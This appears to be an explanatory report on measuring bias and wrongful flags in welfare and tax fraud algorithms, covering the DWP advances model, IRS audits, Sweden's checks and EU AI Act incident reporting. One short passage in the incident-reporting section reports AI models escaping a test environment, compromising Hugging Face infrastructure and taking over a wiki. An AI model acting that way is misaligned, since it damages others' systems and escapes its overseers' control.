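The conclusion doesn't follow even if everything before it is true, because a "sign of fraud" is whatever the system treats as one, and honest people can show it too. If people in group B more often work in warehouses and care homes that pay every four weeks, the system will more often record two paydays in one month and flag them, though they are no less honest than anyone else.

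The hit rates are a decent test of the argument. If group B committed four times as much fraud, and the system were equally good at spotting it in both groups, flags would be correct about equally often for each. In this office, flags on group B are correct a quarter as often as flags on the other group. Comparing the amount of confirmed fraud is a worse test, because staff find fraud only in the cases they check.

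Now suppose the official is right, and 8% of group B (1,600 people) are not entitled. The system still flags 2,500 people in group B but is right about 800, so the hit rate is 32% and the miss rate is 50%, the same as in group A. It wrongly flags 1,700 of the 18,400 honest people in group B, which is 9.2%. An honest person in group B is still 4.3 times as likely as one in group A to wrongly lose their money.

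This isn't a quirk of the numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that is not entitled, *h* the hit rate and *m* the miss rate. Per claim, the system makes *p*(1 − *m*) right flags. Each right flag comes with (1 − *h*)/*h* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the entitled share, 1 − *p*, gives:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *h*) ÷ *h*] × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two groups have different fraud rates, but the same share of flags is correct in both and the system misses the same share of fraud cases in both. The false positive rates of the two groups must then differ, unless the system never wrongly flags anyone or never catches anyone. So when fraud rates really do differ, an agency must choose which kind of equality it wants, and better engineering won't remove that choice.

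Defenders of equal hit rates argue that the office treats equally suspicious claims equally. Those who prefer equal false positive rates reply that honest people bear the consequences of what others in their group do. How much this matters depends largely on what happens to the people flagged. A 4.3-fold difference between groups is tolerable if a flag leads to an extra phone call, but not if it leads to the loss of a month's rent.

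### Why equal hit rates can mislead

Comparing hit rates is an old test for discrimination, associated with the economist Gary Becker. It assumes that if officers search one group on weaker evidence, they will find something less often when they search that group. A well-known flaw is that the test compares the average flagged case in each group, while unfair treatment happens at the threshold, the level of risk above which the system raises a flag.

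Imagine that the office knows each claim's true risk of being wrong. The table shows two ways in which it could set its thresholds.

| | Threshold | Claims above it | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same threshold:** group A | 10% | 1,000 at 12% risk, 1,000 at 60% | 36% |
| **Same threshold:** group B | 10% | 1,000 at 12% risk, 200 at 60% | 20% |
| **Different thresholds:** group A | 30% | 1,000 at 40% risk | 40% |
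| **Different thresholds:** group B | 10% | 500 at 12% risk, 700 at 60% | 40% |

When the office uses the same threshold for both groups, their hit rates differ only because group A has more blatant cases, which raise its average. The hit rates are equal when the thresholds differ, but the office then stops people in group B at a 12% risk and would not stop someone in group A at the same risk.

A system can in effect apply different risk thresholds to two groups without anyone intending it. For example, a score of 0.7 might correspond to a 40% risk in one group and a 12% risk in the other because the system learned mostly from the records of one of the groups.

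A better test is to compare the cases just above the threshold for flagging, such as the 200 lowest-scoring flags in each group. If 12% of these flags are correct in one group and 40% in the other, the system is applying a harsher standard to the first group. This test requires the scores, which outsiders almost never have.

### The Universal Credit advances model

The UK's model for Universal Credit advances is one of the few working systems for which a government has published both relative flag rates and relative hit rates. People used to have to attend an appointment to get an advance. According to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), the National Audit Office found in 2020 that there were about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth £98 million to £147 million, in the first year and a half of online applications.

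DWP responded with several controls, including the model, which was trained on the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent.

DWP found the model 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud. It describes the sample as combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk requests, its fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests, so the model could be at most twice as effective. DWP must therefore have either weighted the results or sampled the same fraction of each kind of request.

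DWP's estimate of fraud and error in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25, but the model's direct contribution looks small. Schofield told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years and that the department's wider controls had prevented far greater losses.

#### How DWP compared the groups

DWP's fairness assessment covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025, with one request picked at random for anyone who made several. "Risking disparity" compares how often groups are flagged, and "outcome disparity" compares the share of flags that were correct, meaning a caseworker refused the advance. Both measures compare each group with the largest one.

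DWP calls a relative likelihood "notable" if it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. This is the four-fifths rule, which US regulators adopted in the 1970s as a rough check on hiring. The upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.8, so the result is the same whichever group is the comparator. The range is a convention about the size of the ratio and doesn't account for how many people are affected. A ratio of 1.24 in a group of 300,000 could easily mean more harm than a ratio of 3 in a group of 500.

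The first two columns of figures below are DWP's. The last column is calculated using an assumed hit rate of 20% in each comparison group, as in the invented office.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative flag rate | Relative hit rate | Relative rate of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
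| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 58.7 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.29 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The figure of 49 is less dramatic than it looks because few people over 66 can get Universal Credit, and they made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model flagged them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its flags were correct little more than half as often.

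#### Wrong flags for non-UK nationals

The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and caseworkers refused about the same share of the flagged requests in both groups. If a flag counts as wrong when the caseworker did not refuse the request, these two published ratios imply that non-UK nationals were wrongly flagged roughly twice as often. The similar refusal rates therefore don't show that the flags were fair.

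Let *f* be the flag rate for UK nationals and *h* their hit rate. The model wrongly flags *f*(1 − *h*) of them. For non-UK nationals the flag rate is 2.27*f* and the hit rate is 0.97*h*, so it wrongly flags 2.27*f*(1 − 0.97*h*). Dividing one by the other:

relative rate of wrong flags = 2.27 × (1 − 0.97*h*) ÷ (1 − *h*)

Since 0.97*h* is smaller than *h*, the fraction is at least 1, whatever *h* is. Per claimant, the model therefore wrongly flagged non-UK nationals at least 2.27 times as often. If *h* is 20%, the ratio is 2.29, and if *h* is 5% it is still 2.27. (The 0.97 is not statistically different from 1. Had the true figure been 1.03, the ratio at a 20% hit rate would be 2.25, so little turns on this.)

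The calculation assumes that caseworkers' decisions are correct. Caseworkers don't know which requests the model picked, but they see the whole file, which may well reveal the claimant's nationality. If they refuse some honest people because foreign documents are harder to verify, the true hit rate for non-UK nationals is lower than the published one, and the true rate of wrong flags is higher.

DWP says the 2.27 should not be read as a fact about non-UK nationals, because fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances. A fraudulent request may therefore resemble honest requests from a particular group without coming from anyone in it. This is a good reply to the claim that non-UK nationals commit more fraud, but it doesn't help honest non-UK nationals whose requests resemble fraudulent ones.

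#### Why DWP called the couples' result "consistent"

The hit rate for couples was 0.24 times the rate for single people, by far the worst result for any group of reasonable size. DWP still counted this as a sign that the model was working well. But it listed the result for non-UK nationals, whose hit rate was nearly equal to that of UK nationals, as an inconsistency that called for retraining.

DWP reasons that its two measures should move in the same direction. The model flagged couples less often than single people (a ratio of 0.83) and was right about them less often (0.24). Because both ratios are below 1, DWP assessed the result as "good", taking it as an indication that flag rates match how common fraud is in each group.

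But a hit rate measures how often flags are right, not how common fraud is in a group, because only flagged people count towards it. A system that flags a group at random will have a low hit rate there if fraud is rare in the group, and it would pass DWP's test as long as it also flagged that group slightly less often than the others. Multiplying the ratio of flag rates by the ratio of hit rates shows how far off the targeting was. Caseworkers confirmed 0.83 × 0.24 = 0.20 times as much fraud per request among couples as among single people, yet the model flagged couples 0.83 times as often.

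By the formula above, the model wrongly flagged couples about as often as single people if the hit rate for single people was 21%, and more often if it was higher. So couples may not have benefited from their lower flag rate.

#### What the missing absolute rates hide

DWP published only ratios, so a relative hit rate of 0.97 could mean 87% against 90%, in which case the model performs very well, or 4.85% against 5%, in which case it performs poorly. Asked in Parliament whether DWP collects data on false positives from "algorithmic fraud detection tools", the minister Andrew Western replied in July 2025 that the department did not use that term, and pointed to the fairness assessment.

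The odd result for people over 66 makes it possible to recover some of what is missing:

1. No group can have a flag rate above 100%. The model flagged people over 66 at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, so it flagged at most 1 ÷ 49.24 = 2.0% of the latter.
2. Multiplying by the other ratios gives ceilings for the other ages, such as 3.4% for people aged 16 to 24 and 5.7% for people aged 55 to 65. Because people aged 35 to 44 are the largest group, the overall flag rate can't be above about 4%, whatever the mix of ages.
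3. The share of all fraudulent requests that a model catches equals its flag rate multiplied by its advantage over random checking. (In the invented office, that is 5% × 10 = 50%.) For the advances model it is at most 4% × 2.9, or about 12%.

The model therefore missed at least 88% of the requests that caseworkers would have confirmed as fraudulent. Other controls may have caught some of these.

A rougher calculation gives a range for the hit rate, the share of flags that were right. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by Big Brother Watch, a UK campaign group that obtained internal documents, puts the number of people the model scores at around one million a year. A flag rate of 4% would mean at most 40,000 flags. Caseworkers refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or 2,300 a year, so at least 6% of the flags were right. The estimate of total fraud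 in advances puts the upper limit at about 22%. Staff would then have approved flagged requests from roughly 8,000 to 37,000 people a year. These figures mix different years and rely on the crude 22% estimate, so they could be some way out. DWP could quickly replace them with the true ones.

#### DWP's response and the 2026 updates

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment, and kept the model running. It based this on the caseworker's review, refused applicants' ability to apply again, and the median delay of one day for approved requests. These are reasonable points about severity, but they don't address whether the model treats groups equally. DWP accepted that for some ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Retraining may help, but it can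 also move the burden from one group to another, as Amsterdam found in its own pilot.

Outsiders had difficulty getting this information. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that MPs had asked for the results of an earlier assessment, "in confidence if necessary". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained an 11-page internal analysis under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis had already found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. When DWP published its transparency record for the model in December 2025, it withheld 17 fields, including the quantities of data and how it collects them, saying that the details could help fraudsters, according to Trendall. That may justify hiding which features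 the model uses, but it's hard to see how knowing the hit rate would help a fraudster.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model. DWP had shown the IMA classified information. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA was satisfied that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage.

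The assurance rules out the most blatant problem, direct use of nationality, which the tax authority's risk model did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but it doesn't rule out unequal outcomes. The ratio of 2.27 comes from DWP's own data on the model's flags, and if nationality was not an input during that year, other features of the claims produced the ratio. DWP didn't publish separate figures for EU citizens, who might fare better than other non-UK nationals, but the IMA gave no figures to show this.

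DWP also sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, dated 10 July 2026. The committee published it on 3 September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The answer to Ben Spencer that UK Parliament published in October still gave no rates by group.

DWP's test of an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review could affect more people than the advances model, because DWP completes more than 900,000 of these reviews a year and the advances model flags at most 40,000 requests. Researchers warn that some claimants could lose out, according to IBTimes UK. Big Brother Watch reports that internal analyses of DWP's pilot tools also found disparities between groups. DWP could publish the flag rate and hit rate for each group before it extends the test.

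### When nobody records the group

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. It asks Universal Credit claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire, and analyses the answers on a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given one. The response rate among claimants the model flagged was below that threshold. DWP also found no direct proxies for these characteristics, and warned that nationality can't stand in for race, or a reported illness for disability. In evidence to MPs quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International said that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

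A threshold of this kind is reasonable because people who don't answer may differ from those who do, and fraudsters in particular have little reason to fill in an equality form. However, it is often possible to learn something useful when fewer than 70% of people answer.

Suppose the invented office knows from a survey that 20,000 of its claimants belong to group B, but learns a flagged person's group only if they answer an optional question. Of the 5,000 people it flagged, 3,000 answer, and 1,500 of them belong to group B. The other 2,000 could all be in group A or all in group B, so group B received between 1,500 and 3,500 flags.

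- **If none of the 2,000 is in group B**, the flag rates are 7.5% for B and 4.4% for A, and the relative likelihood is 1.7.
- **If all of them are in group B**, the rates are 17.5% and 1.9%, and the relative likelihood is 9.3.

The range is wide, but even its lower end is outside DWP's band. Under a 70% rule, the office would publish nothing. If the disparity were smaller, the range might include 1, and the office would have to say that it didn't know whether the groups differed.

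Data protection law is a further obstacle, though a smaller one than agencies sometimes suggest. In the EU and the UK, ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation are "special category" data, which an organisation may process only under certain conditions. One of the UK conditions covers monitoring equality of treatment, as long as the organisation doesn't use the data to make decisions about particular individuals. If people answer questions about these characteristics, an office could therefore keep the answers in a separate file that only its statisticians can open, and compare error rates there.

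### Estimating race in US tax audits

When nobody has asked people which group they belong to, researchers can estimate it from other information. The best-known example in public administration is a study of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which doesn't record taxpayers' race. In research first released in 2023, Hadi Elzayn, Daniel Ho, Jacob Goldin and colleagues analysed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year.

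The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They started with the share of people with that surname who are Black, then raised or lowered it according to how common the first name is among Black people compared with others, and did the same for the neighbourhood. This method assumes that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live, which is only roughly true.

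#### From probabilities to a range

Calculating audit rates from probabilities is difficult. For example, suppose the invented office knows only what share of each district belongs to group B.

| District | Claims | Share in group B | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 20,000 | 60% | 1,750 | 8.75% |
| Hilltop | 80,000 | 10% | 3,250 | 4.06% |

One method divides each district's flags between the groups in proportion to their share of its population. Group B gets 60% of Riverside's flags and 10% of Hilltop's, which is 1,050 + 325 = 1,375 flags for 20,000 people, or 6.9%. Group A gets the other 3,625, or 4.5%. The method therefore estimates that people in group B are about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged. This is correct if the system flags both groups at the same rate within each district. If it flags group B more often within each district, the method assigns some of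 B's flags to A and the estimate is too low.

Another method fits a straight line to the flag rates of the two districts. The rate rises by 4.69 points as group B's share goes from 10% to 60%, so the line gives a rate of 3.1% for a district with nobody from group B and 12.5% for a district with only group B. The relative likelihood is 4. This is correct if each group has the same flag rate wherever its members live. If living in Riverside raises the flag rate for both groups, the method attributes the effect of the district to group B, and the estimate is too high.

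So the same records are compatible with ratios of both 1.5 and 4. The true ratio lies between them under fairly mild conditions, which are roughly that the system doesn't flag members of group B less often than their neighbours, and that living in a district with more of group B doesn't lower anyone's flag rate. Elzayn and colleagues proved the general version of this result and used it to produce a range. They checked the conditions on taxpayers they could match to North Carolina's voter records, which include self-reported race.

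#### What the study found

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else, although it didn't use race to select them. Much of the difference arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers made up about 21% of those claiming the credit and 43% of those audited over it. Their audit rate was therefore about 2.8 times that of other claimants ((43 ÷ 21) ÷ (57 ÷ 79)), close to the bottom of the range for all taxpayers.

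The researchers then used data from the IRS's random audits, which include people the selection system would not have chosen, to test the argument that Black taxpayers are audited more because they commit more fraud. In simulations, choosing the returns with the most underreported tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. Their rates did rise when returns were chosen to keep down the "no-change rate" (the share of audits that find nothing), when selection focused on wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, and when the number of audits of more complicated returns was limited.

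The no-change rate is one minus the hit rate, which is the share of audits in which the agency finds an error. An agency that tries to maximise its hit rate will favour simple cases with small, likely errors over difficult ones with large sums at stake. The IRS could have raised its hit rate, but doing so would have widened the disparity between groups, which is a good reason not to use the hit rate as the only target.

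The study doesn't identify which audits were wrong, so it can't give the rate at which honest Black taxpayers were audited. Its estimated range is wide, it covers a single tax year, and its simulations only show which policies could have produced the disparity.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce the number of audits by letter of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit and some similar credits. This should have spared many honest people some paperwork, but it would not by itself change the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants, because halving everyone's rate leaves the ratio the same. The IRS also said it would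 change how it selects cases, which could change the ratio.

### Sweden's sick-child checks

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine learning system to score applications for a benefit paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. Applications with high scores went to investigators. People outside the agency compared groups using data held by the agency's supervisor.

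In November 2024 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis of the system's results from 2017. Their figures came from the inspectorate that oversees social insurance, which had questioned in a report six years earlier whether the system treated applicants equally. The figures included both people the system had flagged and people the agency had picked at random, so the journalists could estimate how often the system flagged honest applicants in each group. The system wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a university degree more often than others.

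The agency said the system complied with Swedish law. It had resisted giving out details for much the same reason as DWP. Amnesty International called on the agency to abandon the system immediately.

Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in 2025, and the agency stopped using the system during the inquiry. The authority closed the case because the risk had ended, so it never ruled on whether the differences were lawful.

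## Incident reports

An incident is an event in which a system's use led, or nearly led, to harm. Anyone who notices one can report it, including a caseworker, a software supplier, a charity or a journalist. Incident reports start from an event, unlike error audits, appeals and comparisons between groups, which all start from an agency's case files.

Suppose that in February the invented office changes a rule in its system, and the new rule treats two paydays in one month as a doubled income. The change could leave four kinds of record:

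| Record | Who makes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Anyone who notices | The faulty rule and the people whose money it stopped |
| Near-miss report | Usually staff | Wrong flags from the rule that a caseworker cleared before the payment run |
| Complaint | A claimant | How the office treated her, such as a six-week wait for a reply |
| Appeal | A claimant | The decision to stop her payments, which she wants the office to reverse |

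A complaint or an appeal normally concerns one person's case, while an incident report can cover everyone affected by the same rule. A caseworker who sees the same mistake three times in a morning can report it before any claimant has worked out what went wrong. Near misses are worth recording because the same fault often stops other people's payments.

### Definitions and deadlines

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The OECD defines an "AI incident" more broadly and a "serious AI incident" more strictly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes all three definitions.

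| Harm to | AI Act: serious incident | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Death or serious harm | Any injury or harm | Death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Any disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach |
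| Property and environment | Serious harm | Any harm, including to communities | Serious harm, including to communities |

The OECD calls an event that could cause harm an "AI hazard". The AI Act has no such category and requires reports only of "serious" incidents.

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the national authority that supervises the market. The provider has 15 days from the time it or the user becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several countries. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

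The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A benefit office that builds its own system would have to file the report itself. An office that buys one must tell the supplier and the authorities, within 24 hours according to the Commission's draft, and the supplier then files the report. Many suppliers to American governments left performance results off their disclosure forms, so relying on suppliers to report their own products' failures seems optimistic.

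Providers of benefit systems probably don't have to report incidents yet, because the duty covers high-risk systems. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules on those systems, including the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as access to essential services. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists a separate deadline of August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which gives systems already in use longer to comply. When FPF described the changes in mid-2026, the Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73.

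The Act probably wouldn't cover some of the worst failures. It applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, whereas Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS applied rules that people had written. HMRC's matching of travel records would probably fall outside it too.

### One incident, 4,000 or none?

In this example, the invented office is in the EU and its system counts as high-risk AI. The system stops payments to 4,000 entitled people, and each loses £500, a month's payment, but nobody dies.

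A lawyer for the office could go through the four harms and argue that there was no serious incident:

1. **Health.** Nobody has shown that a claimant became seriously ill. The Commission's draft does include psychological illness that stops people from functioning day to day, and 4,000 households without income might well contain a few cases. But somebody would have to find those people and show that they would probably have stayed well if the office had paid them.
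2. **Infrastructure.** The office can pay the arrears, so the disruption isn't irreversible.
3. **Property.** The draft's tests seem designed for physical objects. They ask, for example, whether the owner can still use the thing, and whether the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price.
4. **Rights.** Entitlement to benefits usually comes from national law, so a wrong decision isn't automatically a breach of EU law. Besides, the Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale".

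The lawyer's position is weakest on rights. The Commission's examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender and a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The invented office's system wrongly flags honest people in group B 5.4 times as often as those in group A. The office would probably have to report this if group B were an ethnic minority, but it might not if the same 4,000 mistakes were spread evenly, even though just as many people would be short of £500.

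The property argument depends on whether the stopped payments are counted separately or together. The Commission's draft advises judging seriousness by the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm, and it lists the effect on people's livelihoods among the tests for property. Counted separately, the payments are 4,000 events worth £500 each, and the office can dismiss them one at a time. Counted together, they are one event that cost 4,000 households a total of £2 million. The OECD's definition supports counting them together, because it allows an incident to be a "series of events".

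The office could also deny that the system malfunctioned. The draft describes a malfunction as a system failing to perform as intended or to achieve the performance its provider stated. Four in five of this system's flags are wrong, but if its documentation gives a 20% hit rate, it is performing as stated. The draft lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents, which ought to defeat this argument, but a final version could be more explicit.

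The most sensible approach is to file one incident report for each cause and record how many people it affected. In the invented office, the two-payday fault would be one incident affecting 1,500 people, lost letters would be a second, and matching claimants to the wrong person would be a third. Filing 4,000 separate reports would make the shared causes hard to see, and filing a single report would mix faults that need different repairs.

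The number of incidents is not a good measure of harm. Suppose an office has one incident this year that harms 4,000 people, and next year has 12 that harm three people each. The number of incidents has risen twelvefold, while the number of people harmed has fallen by 99%. Publishing only the number of incidents would mislead readers, perhaps unintentionally.

### Who files reports, and about what

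The best-known public collections of AI incidents depend largely on the news. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers AI-related headlines from around the world, and the MIT AI Risk Repository categorizes the entries in the AI Incident Database. Their entries are typically news events related to an AI system.

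Government systems therefore appear in incident databases when journalists write about them. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers the New Orleans police's general use of facial recognition software despite a ban, not any particular person the software misidentified. A collection organised by news event would have one entry for Robodebt, which wrongly took money from 381,000 people, and one for a chatbot's embarrassing answer. It would have no entry for the invented office unless a reporter wrote about it.

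Companies have also begun to file official reports in the EU, under a separate part of the AI Act that covers the most powerful general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. It later reported that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Neither report involved a government decision about a person.

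### Why a count of reports is not a rate

As with appeals, the number of reports depends on how many people a system harmed and what share of them report it, and nobody knows that share. Suppose one office harms 4,000 people and 1% of them report it, while another harms 400 and 20% of them report it. The first office will receive 40 reports and the second 80, even though the second harmed a tenth as many people. The second office's reporting rate might be higher because it prints a telephone number at the top of every letter.

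With appeals, an agency knows how many decisions people could have challenged, but public incident databases seldom record how many decisions a system has made. That number matters because 80 reports about a system that handles 100,000 claims would be more worrying than 80 about one that handles ten million. Dai and colleagues point out that users of the existing databases can do little more than tabulate roughly how often different kinds of news event occur.

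Comparisons over time are not much more reliable. If a newspaper runs a story about the invented office in May, people who lost money in January will realise what happened and report it in June. Reports will then surge five months after the harm occurred. When interest fades in the autumn, reports will fall, and the office will appear to have solved the problem even if the harm continues.

### Estimating the total from two lists

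Outsiders can sometimes estimate the total number of people affected from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch and mark some, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose 300 of the people whose money the invented office wrongly stopped have complained to the office, and 200 have gone to advice charities. Fifteen names are on both lists. The calculation goes like this:

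1. Of the 200 people who went to a charity, 15 had also complained to the office, which is 7.5%.
2. If going to a charity has nothing to do with complaining, then about 7.5% of everyone affected must have complained.
3. The office received 300 complaints, so the total is 300 ÷ 0.075 = 4,000.

The estimated number of people affected is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of names they share, or (300 × 200) ÷ 15 = 4,000. The lists contain 485 different people, so by this estimate more than 3,500 of those affected are on neither.

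The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a small overlap. By chance, the lists could easily have shared anywhere from about 8 to 25 names, which would put the total between 2,400 and 7,500. Longer lists would narrow the range.

A bigger problem is that the overlap between the lists may not be due to chance alone. The rows of the next table differ only in the size of that overlap. In each row, the office has wrongly stopped 4,000 people's payments, 300 people have complained and 200 have gone to a charity.

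| What determines the overlap | Names on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but chance | 15 | 4,000 |
| Charities encourage their clients to complain | 60 | 1,000 |
| People who have complained see no need for a charity | 5 | 12,000 |
| Some people are much readier to seek help than others | 39 | about 1,500 |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to detect. In this example, 1,000 of the affected people are confident about dealing with officials, and 24% of them complain and 16% go to a charity. Among the other 3,000, only 2% complain and 1.3% go to a charity. Within each group, complaining has no effect on whether someone goes to a charity. Nearly all the names that appear in both sets of records come from the confident group, so the method mostly estimates the size of that group and misses people who rarely ask for help.

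Charities that send clients to the complaints line and differences in people's confidence both push the estimate down. These effects seem more likely than ones that push it up, so it is usually reasonable to treat the result as a minimum. But the estimate can also be too high. If five of the 15 matches are missed because of misspelt names, it rises to 6,000. If some people on the lists rightly lost their money, the estimate will include others like them, so somebody has to check the 485 cases first.

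A third list, such as one of people who wrote to their MP, helps show whether two of the lists are connected. An audit of 400 random stops would still give a better estimate, with a range of 3,800 to 4,200 people. But a charity and an ombudsman could use the two-list method without access to the office's full records.

### Groups that appear too often among reports

Reports can also show who is being harmed, even when they can't show how many people are. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system.

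Group B makes up 20% of the invented office's claimants but 57.5% of its wrong stops (2,300 of 4,000). If everyone who was wrongly stopped is equally likely to report, and nobody else reports, B will file about 57.5% of the reports. That is 2.9 times its share of claimants, and the office also wrongly stops people in B at 2.9 times the average rate for all claimants.

Groups may differ in how readily they report, so the method needs an assumption about that. The relationship is:

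relative risk = over-representation ÷ relative reporting

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its over-representation is its share of reports divided by its share of the population. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per harmed person divided by the same figure for everyone. Relative risk equals over-representation divided by relative reporting. Nobody knows the relative reporting, but an analyst may be willing to assume an upper limit. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and its harmed members report at no more than 1.25 times the average rate, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4.

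A ceiling protects against blaming the system when a group merely complains more. It does nothing for groups that complain less:

| How readily people in B report, compared with A | B's share of reports | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 57.5% | 2.9 |
| Half as readily | 40% | 2.0 |
| A tenth as readily | 12% | 0.6 |

In the last row, B looks better treated than average. Finding no disparity in reports is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly for people who don't speak the office's language or are afraid of the office.

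Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the absolute rate of harm from stronger assumptions. Let *β* be the over-representation, *t* the rate at which harmed people in the group report, and *f* the rate at which unharmed people in it report, with both rates divided by the average reporting rate for the whole population. Then:

share of the group harmed ≥ (*β* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*)

For example, if *β* is 1.5, *f* is 1 and *t* is 2, at least half of the group was harmed. The formula only works if *t* is larger than *f*, so it fails if people report for reasons unrelated to harm.

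#### Testing while the reports come in

The method is meant to raise an alarm as early as possible, so it checks the figures after every report. An ordinary statistical test repeated this way would eventually raise a false alarm, just as someone who tests a fair coin after every toss will eventually get a result that looks suspicious.

One of the two solutions in the paper works like a bet. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly at the analyst's chosen limit, such as twice its share of the population. If the true share is at or below the limit, the gambler is unlikely to get rich, however long the game lasts. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the share is above the limit. With 29 groups, raising the alarm when any gambler reaches £290 keeps the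 chance of any false alarm to at most 10%. The other solution counts the reports from each group and compares the count with a threshold that allows for repeated checking.

The researchers tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, and processed them in date order. With the limit set at twice a group's share of the population, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A less strict version of the counting test flagged the young men after only 34 reports.

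This is an impressive result on real reports, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and selected those reports in advance. In early 2021, somebody would first have had to suspect it.

The researchers also used 2019 data on US mortgage applications to three of the largest lenders. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No applicant had filed a report, so the researchers simulated reports. In one version, people in good financial health were the most likely to report a refusal. In another, everyone who was refused reported it. In a third, people in poor financial health were the most likely to report.

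| Reports needed by the betting test, on average | Limit of 1.2 | Limit of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Financially healthy people report most | 638 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused reports | 519 | 9,977 |
| Financially unhealthy people report most | 403 | 4,629 |

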